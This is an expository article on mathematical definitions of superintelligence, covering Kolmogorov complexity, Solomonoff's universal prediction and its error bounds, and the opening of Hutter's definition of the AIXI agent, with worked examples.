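# Formal definitions of superintelligence from Kolmogorov complexity and universal sequence prediction

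## What do these definitions try to capture, and what do they build on?

Superintelligence is a level of intelligence far above that of any human being. Most definitions of it are a sentence or two of ordinary language, but a smaller line of research tries to define it mathematically, with tools from the theory of computation. This research builds on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. Researchers use it to define precisely which explanations of the data are simple. They then define an ideal predictor (Solomonoff induction), an ideal decision-maker (AIXI), and a scale on which every agent has a position, with AIXI at the top. In this approach, superintelligence means a high position on the scale.

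### Verbal definitions

In an early definition, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The definition hardly needs to be exact for this argument, which works as long as the activities include machine design.

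The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name and a broader scope. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among these fields. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious, but Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they perform much worse than a single human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

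All these versions depend on a list of fields that nobody has written down. Applying "practically every field" requires counting fields, and the count depends on how one divides the subject matter. Mathematics could be one field or fifty. If a machine is far ahead of humans in biology but slightly behind in negotiation, someone has to decide how much each matters. The standard of comparison also differs, from the cleverest individual in Good's definition to "humans" in Bostrom's book. And if two machines both surpass every human in every field, none of these definitions provides a way to rank one above the other.

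Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that an IQ score places a person relative to a population. A relative score suits machines poorly, because some could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population changes whenever the technology does, so they wanted an absolute measure. They also noticed an ambiguity in psychologists' definitions that Good's and Bostrom's share. A child learns quickly but knows less than an adult, so a definition has to specify whether learning speed or knowledge counts for more. Researchers still discuss such questions, and Google DeepMind published its own characterisation of artificial superintelligence in 2026.

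### From prediction to a scale

The formal approach starts from a problem already raised in Good's paper, which is how to estimate the probability of events that have never occurred. Good thought this was one of the main difficulties in retrieving information, and that it should matter for intelligence because people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances.

The formal approach has three steps. The first defines ideal prediction, which assigns the right probability to each possible continuation of any sequence of data. The second turns the predictor into an agent whose choices affect what it observes next, and identifies which choices lead to the most success. The third scores every agent by how well it does across all the environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. This last step addresses the gaps in the verbal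 definitions by including all computable tasks, weighting them by program length, and comparing agents with a fixed mathematical ideal instead of a human population.

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the central idea independently. Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a theory of information, and Chaitin a theory of randomness. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, dates their publications to 1964, 1965 and 1966 respectively. The work on prediction starts with Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), which describes several models of induction. One of them gives a sequence of symbols a starting probability that depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it. In the abstract, Solomonoff notes that "few rigorous results are presented" and asks how far the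 results depend on the exact computer.

Leonid Levin later defined Solomonoff's probabilities precisely. In 2000, Marcus Hutter combined them with decision theory to produce AIXI and an ordering of agents by intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn this ordering into a numerical score, the subject of their 2007 paper.

### Programs as strings of bits

The theory represents all data as strings of bits, which are finite rows of 0s and 1s. This loses little generality, since any text, picture or recording on a computer already has that form. A program is also a string of bits. A machine turns one string into another.

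The standard machine is the one Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each symbol under the head and each internal state, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Turing argued that such a machine can compute anything a human clerk could compute by following a fixed procedure. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can take a description of any other Turing machine as part of their input and imitate it. An ordinary laptop is universal apart from its limited memory. The definitions of intelligence use one universal machine, $U$, as the reference machine on which all program lengths are measured.

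A machine needs a way to tell where a program ends. Bédard illustrates the problem with two codes for four symbols. In the first, A is 10, B is 110, C is 1 and D is 0. A receiver who gets 110 cannot tell whether the sender meant B, CA or CCD. In the second, A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111. The stream 0111010110 can then only mean ADABC, and the receiver can decode each symbol as soon as its last bit arrives, because no code word is the beginning, or prefix, of another. Programs in this theory must meet the same condition. In *Algorithmic information theory*, Hutter (2007) ensures this by having the machine $U$ read its input from left to right without backing up, and by defining the program as whatever $U$ has read by the time it halts. Such programs are called self-delimiting programs, or prefix programs.

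The requirement looks like bookkeeping, but it makes a probability out of program length. Suppose that someone feeds $U$ with coin flips, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, because each bit has to come out right and each has a chance of one half. A program one bit longer therefore has half the chance. Since no program is the beginning of another, the flips can spell out at most one of them, and the chances of all programs together cannot exceed 1:

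$$\sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)} \le 1.$$

If no code word is a prefix of another, the weights $2^{-\text{length}}$ of the code words sum to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality. For the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111, the sum is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\tfrac18=1$. Without the prefix condition, the weights could not serve as probabilities. If every string were allowed, the $2^n$ strings of length $n$ would each have weight $2^{-n}$, so each length would contribute 1 and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

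Everything that follows uses the rule that each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Coin flips are a natural way to motivate this rule, but they do not prove that the world is more likely to follow a short program than a long one.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print $x$ and halt:

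$$K(x) := \min_p\{\ell(p) : U(p)=x\}.$$

Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which a short program can produce by printing 0 in a loop. Writing the number one trillion in binary takes 40 bits, and the loop adds some more, so $K$ is perhaps a few hundred bits on any ordinary machine. For a string of a trillion coin flips, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string and copies it out. The copying program is slightly longer than the string itself, because a self-delimiting program must also mark where the string ends. With one of the codes in Bédard's notes, this adds 79 bits for a trillion-bit string, and the copying instruction adds a fixed number more.

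How can one be sure that the coin flips have no clever short program? For an individual string one usually cannot. The digits of π pass for random in many tests and yet a short program prints them, and no program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. But a counting argument shows that such strings are rare. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. The number of strings shorter than that, and so of possible shorter programs, is

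$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{n-1} = 2^n-1,$$

one too few, and each program prints at most one string. So for every length at least one string has no program shorter than itself. The argument gets stronger when one asks for real savings. At most $2^{n-19}-1$ programs are 20 or more bits shorter than $n$, which means that fewer than one string in 500,000 permits a saving of even 20 bits. This holds for strings of a thousand bits and for strings of a trillion. The prefix condition only thins out the supply of short programs further.

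Compressible strings are therefore a tiny minority, and they are the ones with a pattern. Compression is linked to prediction because a predictor can extrapolate a pattern that shortens the description of the data so far.

### Changing the machine

$K$ as just defined depends on $U$, and there are infinitely many universal machines. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

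$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)| \le c.$$

To prove this, let $p$ be the shortest program for $x$ on $U$. Because $V$ is universal, some program $q$ makes it imitate $U$. This $q$ acts as a translator, like a Python interpreter written in another language. When $V$ runs $q$ followed by $p$, it can detect where $q$ ends because $q$ is self-delimiting, and it then runs $p$ as $U$ would and prints $x$. Hence $K_V(x) \le K_U(x)+\ell(q)$. Swapping the machines gives the other direction. The constant $c$ is the length of the longer translator, which does not depend on $x$. The theorem lets us treat complexity as a property of the data rather than of the programming language, and Hutter reports that many regard it as the birth of the field.

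Under the theorem, the choice of machine makes no practical difference for long strings, for example when $c$ is a thousand bits and the string is a trillion bits long. For short strings, the constant can outweigh everything else. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out that this constant can be arbitrarily large. For any string, there is also some machine on which that string has minimal complexity, which *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the most trivial example of the problem.

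Such a machine is easy to build. Let $x$ be the collected plays of Shakespeare. If the first bit of input is 0, $V$ prints the plays and halts. If the first bit is 1, $V$ passes the rest of the input to $U$. $V$ is a universal machine. The plays have a complexity of one bit on $V$, and every other string has a complexity at most one bit higher than on $U$. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of millions of bits.

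Kolmogorov answered that nobody would choose such a machine. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes him as expecting estimates from "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Legg and Hutter likewise write that the constant is small for reasonable machines. Neither remark defines "reasonable", and whether hundreds of bits is small depends on the use. Such a difference is negligible when measuring file size. But when program length sets a probability, a difference of 100 bits changes the weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$, and many hypotheses that one would like to call simple have programs of only a few hundred bits.

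### Agents, environments and rewards

The theory so far includes data and programs but nothing that acts. To add agents, Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into a working definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives signals and sends signals back, and its environment is whatever it exchanges those signals with.

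Legg and Hutter give an agent its goal the way animal trainers do, through rewards. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and stating it in words would require the agent to understand language. Instead, the environment sends a number, the reward, with each observation, and the agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can. Different environments reward different things, so changing the environment is enough to set a new task. As with animals, though, a poor score can mean either that the agent failed at the task or that it never found out what the task was.

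Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses the number of heads (0, 1 or 2) before they settle. The player keeps both coins if the guess is correct and gets nothing otherwise. The guess is the action, the result of the toss is the observation, and the reward is one dollar or zero. With fair coins the best strategy is always to guess 1, which wins half the time, whereas 0 and 2 each win a quarter of the time. Biased coins can change the best guess. If each coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, the probability of two heads is $\theta^2$ and the probability of exactly one is $2\theta(1-\theta)$, so guessing 2 is better than guessing 1 when $\theta$ exceeds two thirds. A player who does not know $\theta$ has to learn it from the tosses.

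In the formal version, the agent and environment take turns, producing a history of observations, rewards and actions, $o_1r_1a_1o_2r_2a_2\dots$. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible action, for every history. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and so is "count the heads and switch to 2 if there are too many". An environment, $\mu$, gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward for every history. In the game with fair coins, after a guess of 1, $\mu$ assigns probability ½ to one head with a reward of a dollar, and ¼ each to no heads and two heads, both without reward. The framework doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so the agent could be a lookup table, a neural network or a person at a keyboard.

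Legg and Hutter think that, with a little imagination, seemingly any game, puzzle or test fits this framework. That is plausible for games and tests, but less obvious for aims that no outside observer can score. The framework simply assumes that a stream of numbers can represent those aims.

### Learning from the tosses

The rule by which an ideal player learns is Bayes' rule. One starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior), multiplies it by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, and rescales so that the results add up to 1. Suppose that the player in the Two Coins Game considers just two hypotheses, fair coins with prior 0.9 and coins that land heads nine times in ten with prior 0.1. The first three rounds all come up two heads. Fair coins do that with probability $0.25^3$ and the biased ones with probability $0.81^3$, so

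$$P(\text{biased}\mid\text{three double heads})=\frac{0.1\times 0.81^3}{0.1\times 0.81^3+0.9\times 0.25^3}\approx 0.79.$$

The player can average the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their new probabilities, without deciding which hypothesis is true. This gives a chance of about 0.69 for another double head and about 0.25 for a single head, so the sensible guess is now 2.

Everything in this calculation follows from the rules of probability except the list of two hypotheses and the numbers 0.9 and 0.1, which were arbitrary. A player who had left biased coins off the list, or given them a prior of zero, would have kept guessing 1 forever. Solomonoff proposed putting every computable hypothesis on the list and setting the starting weights by program length, so that a hypothesis whose shortest program is three bits longer than another's starts with one eighth of the weight.

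## How does universal sequence prediction work?

Solomonoff's proposal requires a single assignment of probabilities to every possible string of data, and there are two standard ways to build it. The first gives each string the probability that a universal computer fed random bits will output it. The second averages all the hypotheses, with weights that depend on program length. The two methods give nearly the same probabilities. For any data source that a computer could simulate, the resulting predictor's total error stays below a fixed limit, however long the data run, and this limit is proportional to the length of the shortest program for the source.

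### Coin flips as programs

The machine that defines $K(x)$ prints a string and halts. A sequence to be predicted may have no end, so the construction uses a monotone machine, which reads its input and writes its output strictly from left to right, cannot erase what it has written, and may run forever. If the input to a universal machine $U$ of this kind is again a series of coin flips, $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

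$$M(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $x*$ stands for any output that begins with $x$. The sum includes only minimal programs, which would not print all of $x$ without their last bit. Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, adds this condition to prevent double counting, because any extension of a program that prints $x$ also prints $x$.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) reaches the same quantity, $M(x)$, by counting. It treats all $2^l$ bit strings of length $l$ as equally likely descriptions of the world and finds the fraction that make the machine print something beginning with $x$. As $l$ grows, this fraction rises towards $M(x)$. The method favours simplicity even though every string counts equally, because a shorter program leaves more of the $l$ bits free and so begins more of the strings.

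To predict, one divides:

$$M(y\mid x) = \frac{M(xy)}{M(x)}.$$

The probability that $M$ assigns to $y$ after $x$ is the share, by weight, of programs whose output begins with $x$ that continue with $y$. The predictor learns by eliminating every program that has printed a wrong symbol. For example, suppose the data is 01 repeated fifty times. A program that contains all 100 symbols and copies them out is at least 100 bits long. If a program that prints 01 in a loop takes 20 bits, it outweighs the copying program by a factor of at least $2^{80}$, about $10^{24}$. The loop continues with 0, so $M$ gives 0 a probability close to 1.

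### Why the probabilities fall short of 1

After any string $x$, the probabilities of the two continuations add up to less than the probability of $x$ itself:

$$M(x0)+M(x1) < M(x).$$

The probability missing from the continuations of $x$ belongs to programs that print $x$ and then stop, or go on computing forever without printing anything more. One cannot remove these programs, because no program can determine for every other program whether more output will come. This is a form of the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. $M$ is therefore a semimeasure. In an ordinary probability measure, the empty string has probability 1, and the probabilities of the one-symbol continuations of $x$ add up to the probability of $x$. In a semimeasure, the empty string may have probability less than 1, and the continuations may add up to less than the probability of $x$.

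Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that after a string $x$ of length $n$, the missing share of the weight is at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$. Their proof puts an instruction to stop after $n$ symbols in front of each program that prints $x$. The instruction adds a fixed number of bits plus the $K(n)$ bits needed to specify $n$, so the programs that stop there have at least that share of the weight.

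Solomonoff fixed this by rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols at each step so that they add up to 1. The rescaled version is never smaller than $M$, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) concludes that it predicts just as well. Solomonoff reports that its errors can shrink much faster than those of $M$.

$M$ is also only lower semicomputable. A computer can run all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a new minimal program has printed $x$. The running total approaches $M(x)$ from below, but there is no general way to compute how much remains to be added.

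### Averaging every hypothesis

The other construction is closer to the calculation with the two coins. It lists the hypotheses $\nu$, gives each one a weight, and adds up the probabilities that they assign to the data:

$$\xi(x) := \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

A toy version with two hypotheses shows how it behaves. Let "alternate 0 and 1, starting with 0" have a 5-bit program and "fair coin" a 3-bit program, so that their weights are $\tfrac1{32}$ and $\tfrac18$. (Both lengths are made up.) The alternation gives the string 010101 probability 1, and the coin gives it $\tfrac1{64}$. Hence

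$$\xi(010101)=\tfrac1{32}\cdot 1+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac1{64}=\tfrac{16}{512}+\tfrac1{512}=\tfrac{17}{512}.$$

The alternation now has a posterior weight of $\tfrac{16}{17}$, about 0.94. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is $\tfrac{16}{17}\cdot1+\tfrac1{17}\cdot\tfrac12$, about 0.97. The coin began with four times the alternation's weight, but each symbol that fits the pattern doubles the alternation's weight relative to the coin's. The two weights were equal after two symbols, and the alternation led by 16 to 1 after six. If the seventh symbol were 1, the alternation's weight would fall to zero permanently. In the full mixture, hypotheses such as "alternate, with occasional faults" would then gain weight.

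No program can list exactly the computable probability measures, so no program can approximate Solomonoff's mixture of them by going through such a list. Hutter credits Levin with the solution of enlarging the list to all lower semicomputable semimeasures. A program can list these because they correspond to the monotone machines. Each machine, fed with coin flips, defines one semimeasure, and every semimeasure on the list comes from some machine, apart from a technicality about the empty string. The mixture of these semimeasures is also lower semicomputable, so it is on the list too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) bases the weight of a hypothesis on the complexity of its number on the list, and a hypothesis that appears several times receives the sum of its weights.

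$M$ and $\xi$ are closely related. Every program for $U$ that produces output consists of a code $I(i)$, which selects the machine $T_i$, followed by a program for $T_i$. If one groups the sum for $M$ by machine, it becomes

$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\lambda_i(x),$$

where $\lambda_i(x)$ is the probability that $T_i$, fed with coin flips, prints something that begins with $x$. So $M$ is a mixture too, but its weights come from the lengths of the codes, which need not equal $K(\nu)$. For one fixed machine, $M(x)$ and $\xi(x)$ are therefore generally different numbers, although each is at most a constant times the other for every $x$. Wood and colleagues also proved the converse. For any such mixture with lower semicomputable weights, some universal machine has an $M$ that equals it on every non-empty string. The two constructions thus define the same set of priors, but a particular machine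 and a particular choice of weights may pick out different members.

Although $M$ is a sum over deterministic programs, it includes the fair coin through the program "copy the rest of the input". Suppose this instruction takes $c$ bits. For any given string of $n$ symbols, exactly one $n$-bit extension of the instruction prints that string. This extension contributes $2^{-c}\cdot2^{-n}$ to the sum, where $2^{-c}$ is the weight of the coin hypothesis and $2^{-n}$ is the probability it gives to the string. More generally, *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) explains that probabilistic hypotheses are averages of deterministic ones, so a mixture of the deterministic ones already covers them.

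### Dominance and the limit on errors

All the guarantees depend on one inequality. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any single term, so for the true source $\mu$ and every string $x$,

$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

This property is called dominance. The mixture assigns any data at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times their probability under the source $\mu$. $M$ has the same property up to a constant factor, because a single term of the grouped sum above is a lower bound on the whole sum.

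The simplest case is a deterministic $\mu$, which produces a single sequence $\alpha_1\alpha_2\dots$ with certainty. Then $\xi(\alpha_1\dots\alpha_n)$ never falls below $2^{-K(\mu)}$. This value is the product of the probabilities that the mixture gave to each symbol in turn, given the symbols before it. If the predictor always names the most probable symbol, then whenever it is wrong, the correct symbol had a probability of at most one half, so the product at least halves. This can happen at most $K(\mu)$ times. The predictor therefore makes at most 100 errors on a sequence with a 100-bit program, even if the sequence is infinite. This argument is a version of the proof in Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*.

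The total probability that the mixture gives to wrong symbols is limited too. Since $1-a\le-\ln a$ for any probability $a$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-\xi(\alpha_t\mid\alpha_{<t})\bigr)\ \le\ K(\mu)\ln 2,$$

where $\alpha_{<t}$ is the sequence before step $t$. For 100 bits the limit is about 69.3. In the toy case, with the two weights rescaled to add up to 1, the alternation starts with weight $\tfrac15$ and the limit is $\ln5$, about 1.61. The actual sum on the alternating sequence is 0.4 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.17 + …, which comes to about 1.37.

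Hutter applies this result to an old puzzle about general laws. Suppose we have observed 1,000 ravens from a population of a million, and all were black. A Bayesian who starts with equal belief in every possible proportion of black ravens assigns probability $\tfrac{1001}{1002}$ to the next one being black, but only about 0.1% to all million being black. If the population is infinite, the claim that all ravens are black has probability zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. The universal prior gives "always black" a positive weight from the start, so evidence can support the law. This weight is large because the program for "always black" is short.

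When the source is random, nobody can avoid errors, and the question becomes how close the mixture's probabilities come to the true ones. The proof has three steps. Dominance limits the relative entropy, which is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the data and the mixture's:

$$D_n := \mathbf E\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right]\le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

Because probabilities of strings are products and logarithms turn products into sums, $D_n$ splits into one non-negative term for each step. Finally, each of these terms is at least as large as the squared difference between the two sets of probabilities at that step. Together they give the convergence theorem, which Solomonoff published in 1978:

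$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf E\sum_{a}\bigl(\xi(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\ \le\ K(\mu)\ln2 .$$

For a source of 100 bits, the limit is again about 69.3. Solomonoff's version is for binary sequences and counts only the error in the probability of a 1, so its limit is about $\tfrac12K(\mu)\ln2$, or 34.7. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the same constant. The two versions agree because, with two symbols, an error in one probability comes with an equal error in the other, so counting both doubles the total. With $M$ in place of $\xi$, the limit grows by a constant that does not depend on the source.

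Because the infinite sum has a finite limit, the errors must tend towards zero. In the binary case, the predicted probability is off by more than 0.1 at an expected total of at most $34.7/0.1^2$, or about 3,470, steps in an endless sequence. Hutter also shows that any other prior that a short program can compute improves the limit by at most a constant, and that for most sources a number of errors proportional to $K(\mu)$ is unavoidable.

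### Compared with a predictor that knows the source

Let $E_\mu$ be the expected number of wrong predictions by someone who knows $\mu$ exactly, and $E_\xi$ the number for the mixture, both over the first $n$ symbols. Hutter proved that

$$E_\xi-E_\mu\ \le\ 2S+2\sqrt{E_\mu S},\qquad S\le K(\mu)\ln 2 .$$

Suppose a source has a complexity of 100 bits and is so noisy that even the informed predictor is wrong a tenth of the time. Over a million symbols, the informed predictor makes 100,000 errors and the mixture makes at most about 5,400 more, which keeps the mixture's error rate below 10.6%. Over a hundred million symbols, the mixture's error rate exceeds the informed predictor's by at most about 0.05 percentage points.

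Some mistakes are worse than others, and Hutter proved a similar bound for any losses between 0 and 1. In one of his examples, carrying an umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while relying on sunglasses gives a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. The umbrella is the better choice whenever the probability of rain exceeds one in eight. Someone who decides using the mixture's probabilities will in the long run lose on average about as little as someone who knows the true ones. The proof assumes that the decision doesn't affect the weather. When actions change what happens next, the problem is no longer pure prediction.

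### Limits of the theorems

The bounds limit the total error but barely constrain when it occurs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that on a computable sequence the error at step $t$ is below $1/t$ for all but a vanishing fraction of steps, but the exceptions can come late. In Hutter's words, the total bounds give "no guarantee on the next instance". After $n$ ones in a row, the probability that $M$ assigns to a 0 coming next is $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. For most $n$ this is below $1/n$. But a number like $2^{20}$ has a short description, so $M$ assigns a higher probability to a 0 after $2^{20}$ ones than after a typical number of ones of similar size. Hutter calls this odd but not completely absurd, since people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000 for a comparable reason. Such peaks cannot be frequent, because the sum of these probabilities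 over all $n$ is finite.

The total bound can also be far too loose. Suppose each symbol is a picture with a complexity of a million bits, and the same picture keeps repeating. The bound allows nearly a million errors, although a person would expect the picture again after seeing it a few times. Hutter gives a separate bound for the errors still to come, which replaces $K(\mu)$ with the complexity of $\mu$ given the data so far, plus $K(n)$. After the first picture, this bound is a small constant.

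There is no general guarantee for uncomputable sources. For example, $M$ always fails on the sequence in which each next symbol is the one to which $M$ assigns the lower probability. No program can print this sequence, because $M$ makes only finitely many errors on any sequence that a program can print. There is still a weaker guarantee that, on any source, the total error of $M$, measured by relative entropy, exceeds that of any computable predictor $\rho$ by at most about $K(\rho)\ln2$. $M$ can therefore fail badly only where every computable predictor with a short program also fails. For a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number, the total error of simple computable predictors grows only like $\tfrac12\ln n$, so $M$ does nearly as well.

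The theorems concern predictions and do not guarantee that the evidence will ever identify the true hypothesis. For example, a coin might be fair on every toss, or it might land heads with probability 0.9 on the first toss and be fair afterwards. Only the first toss changes the weights of these two hypotheses, so a Bayesian may remain unsure forever which is true. This uncertainty does not affect predictions after the first toss, because the hypotheses then give the same probabilities, but it would matter to a scientist who wanted to know whether the first toss was biased.

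### One program or all of them?

People usually choose one theory and work with it. The minimum description length principle (MDL) turns this into a rule, which is to choose the hypothesis that allows the shortest complete description of the data. Such a description has two parts, a program for the hypothesis and an encoding of the data with its help:

$$K(\nu)-\log_2\nu(x).$$

In the toy case, encoding 010101 takes 5 + 0 = 5 bits with the alternation and 3 + 6 = 9 bits with the fair coin, so MDL selects the alternation and predicts 0 with probability 1 instead of 0.97. It therefore assigns probability 0 to a 1, even though a 1 could still come next.

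MDL predictions also converge to the truth, but Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, found that the bound on their errors is exponentially larger than the mixture's. For a source of 100 bits, a bound that grows like $2^{K(\mu)}$ instead of $K(\mu)$ is about $10^{30}$. Deterministic hypotheses illustrate the difference. If one always follows the shortest program that fits the data, an error may eliminate only that program, and almost $2^{100}$ other programs of less than 100 bits could replace it one after another. Each error by the mixture eliminates programs with at least half of the remaining weight. A single hypothesis can still be more practical. According to *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, computing the mixture is often infeasible, and even a good approximation can require a lot of computation.

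This gap is compatible with a theorem about finite strings. The theorem states that the probability that coin flips produce a program for exactly $x$ equals $2^{-K(x)}$ up to a constant factor, so the shortest program accounts for at least a fixed share of the total. But a prediction is a ratio of two such totals. If each is known only to within a factor of two, a ratio of 0.5 cannot be distinguished from a ratio of 1, so the next symbol could have an even chance of appearing or be certain.

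### Prediction and compression

A good predictor can compress data. Standard coding methods can store a symbol in about $-\log_2p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave it, and the receiver can decode it by running the same predictor. After 010101, a 0 takes about 0.04 bits under the toy mixture, while a 1 takes about 5. The string 010101 itself takes $-\log_2\tfrac{17}{512}$, or about 4.9 bits, slightly less than the 5 bits of the best two-part description, because the coin hypothesis also adds some probability to the mixture.

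Taking logarithms in the dominance inequality gives

$$-\log_2\xi(x)\ \le\ -\log_2\mu(x)+K(\mu).$$

Compressing data with the mixture takes at most $K(\mu)$ more bits than compressing it with the true source $\mu$, which is the number of bits needed to send a program for $\mu$ once, in advance. The convergence theorem uses the expected excess length, which is the relative entropy in bits. Multiplied by $\ln2$, it bounds the total squared error. One can also use a compressor to predict the next bit, by compressing the data followed by 0 and the data followed by 1 and giving more probability to the bit that produces the shorter file. Hutter counts ordinary Lempel-Ziv compressors among the crude practical approximations to $M$.

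The link makes expected excess code length on data drawn from the mixture, $\eta$ bits, a natural measure of how far an approximate predictor, such as a trained neural network, falls short of the exact mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) examines how much of the convergence theorem still holds when $\eta$ is small but not zero. Averaged over sources according to their weights, the extra squared error is at most proportional to $\eta$, but for a single source it can be as large as $\eta\cdot2^{K(\mu)}$, up to a constant factor. The proof takes an opening string to which the mixture gives a tiny probability $q$ and replaces the next $N$ predictions after it with coin tosses. This adds at most $qN$ bits to the expected code length, which is very little, but the squared error is $N/2$ for a source that always produces that opening string. If $\eta$ is a millionth of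 a bit and $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, the extra error can be of the order of $10^{24}$, compared with a limit of 69.3 for the exact mixture.

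## How is the ideal agent, AIXI, defined, and what is proved about it?

The error bounds for universal prediction depend on the predictor seeing the next symbol whether or not it guessed right. An agent's observations, however, depend on its actions. An agent that always pulls the left lever of a machine gathers no evidence about the right lever. Actions also have delayed effects, so the action with the best immediate reward may reduce later rewards. An ideal agent has to weigh present reward against future reward, including any it could get by using information it does not yet have. AIXI does this by combining the universal mixture with standard sequential decision theory.

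### The value of a policy

At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Let $h_{<t}$ be the history before step $t$. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is the discounted reward it can expect from then on:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) := \frac{\mathbf E_\nu^\pi[\,\gamma_t r_t+\gamma_{t+1}r_{t+1}+\gamma_{t+2}r_{t+2}+\dots \mid h_{<t}\,]}{\Gamma_t},\qquad \Gamma_t=\gamma_t+\gamma_{t+1}+\gamma_{t+2}+\dots$$

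The expectation averages over everything that could happen if $\pi$ chose the actions and $\nu$ supplied the percepts. The discount weights $\gamma_k$ have a finite sum. Without them, a policy that receives a reward of 0.5 at every step and one that receives 1 would both have infinite total reward, so the totals could not distinguish them. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so the first policy has value 0.5 and the second has value 1.

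The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$, with a fixed $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 99% of the weight falls on the next 459 steps, whatever the agent's age. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls such a stretch the effective horizon. With some other discount weights, the horizon grows as the agent ages. If $\gamma_k=\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, then $\Gamma_t=\frac1t$, and an agent at step $t$ puts half its weight on the next $t$ steps. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, remark that humans, too, generally become less myopic as they grow older. The simplest scheme counts all rewards equally up to a final step $m$ and ignores later ones.

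If the agent knows the true environment $\mu$, it can find the best policy by working backwards. For every history that could precede the last step, it picks the action with the highest expected reward. One step earlier, it adds to each action's expected reward the expected value of the best last action, and so on back to the present. With discounting, the best achievable value satisfies

$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t})=\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\frac{\gamma_t r_t+\Gamma_{t+1}V_\mu^*(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{\Gamma_t}.$$

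This takes a lot of computation, since even two actions and two percepts give $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, possible histories over twenty steps. But it defines the best policy exactly.

### AIXI's equation

Hutter's proposal for an agent that does not know $\mu$ is to do the same calculation with the universal mixture $\xi$ in its place. AIXI is the policy that maximises $V_\xi$. The compact version in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) counts rewards equally up to step $m$ and gives the action at step $k$ as

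$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\bigl[r_k+\dots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

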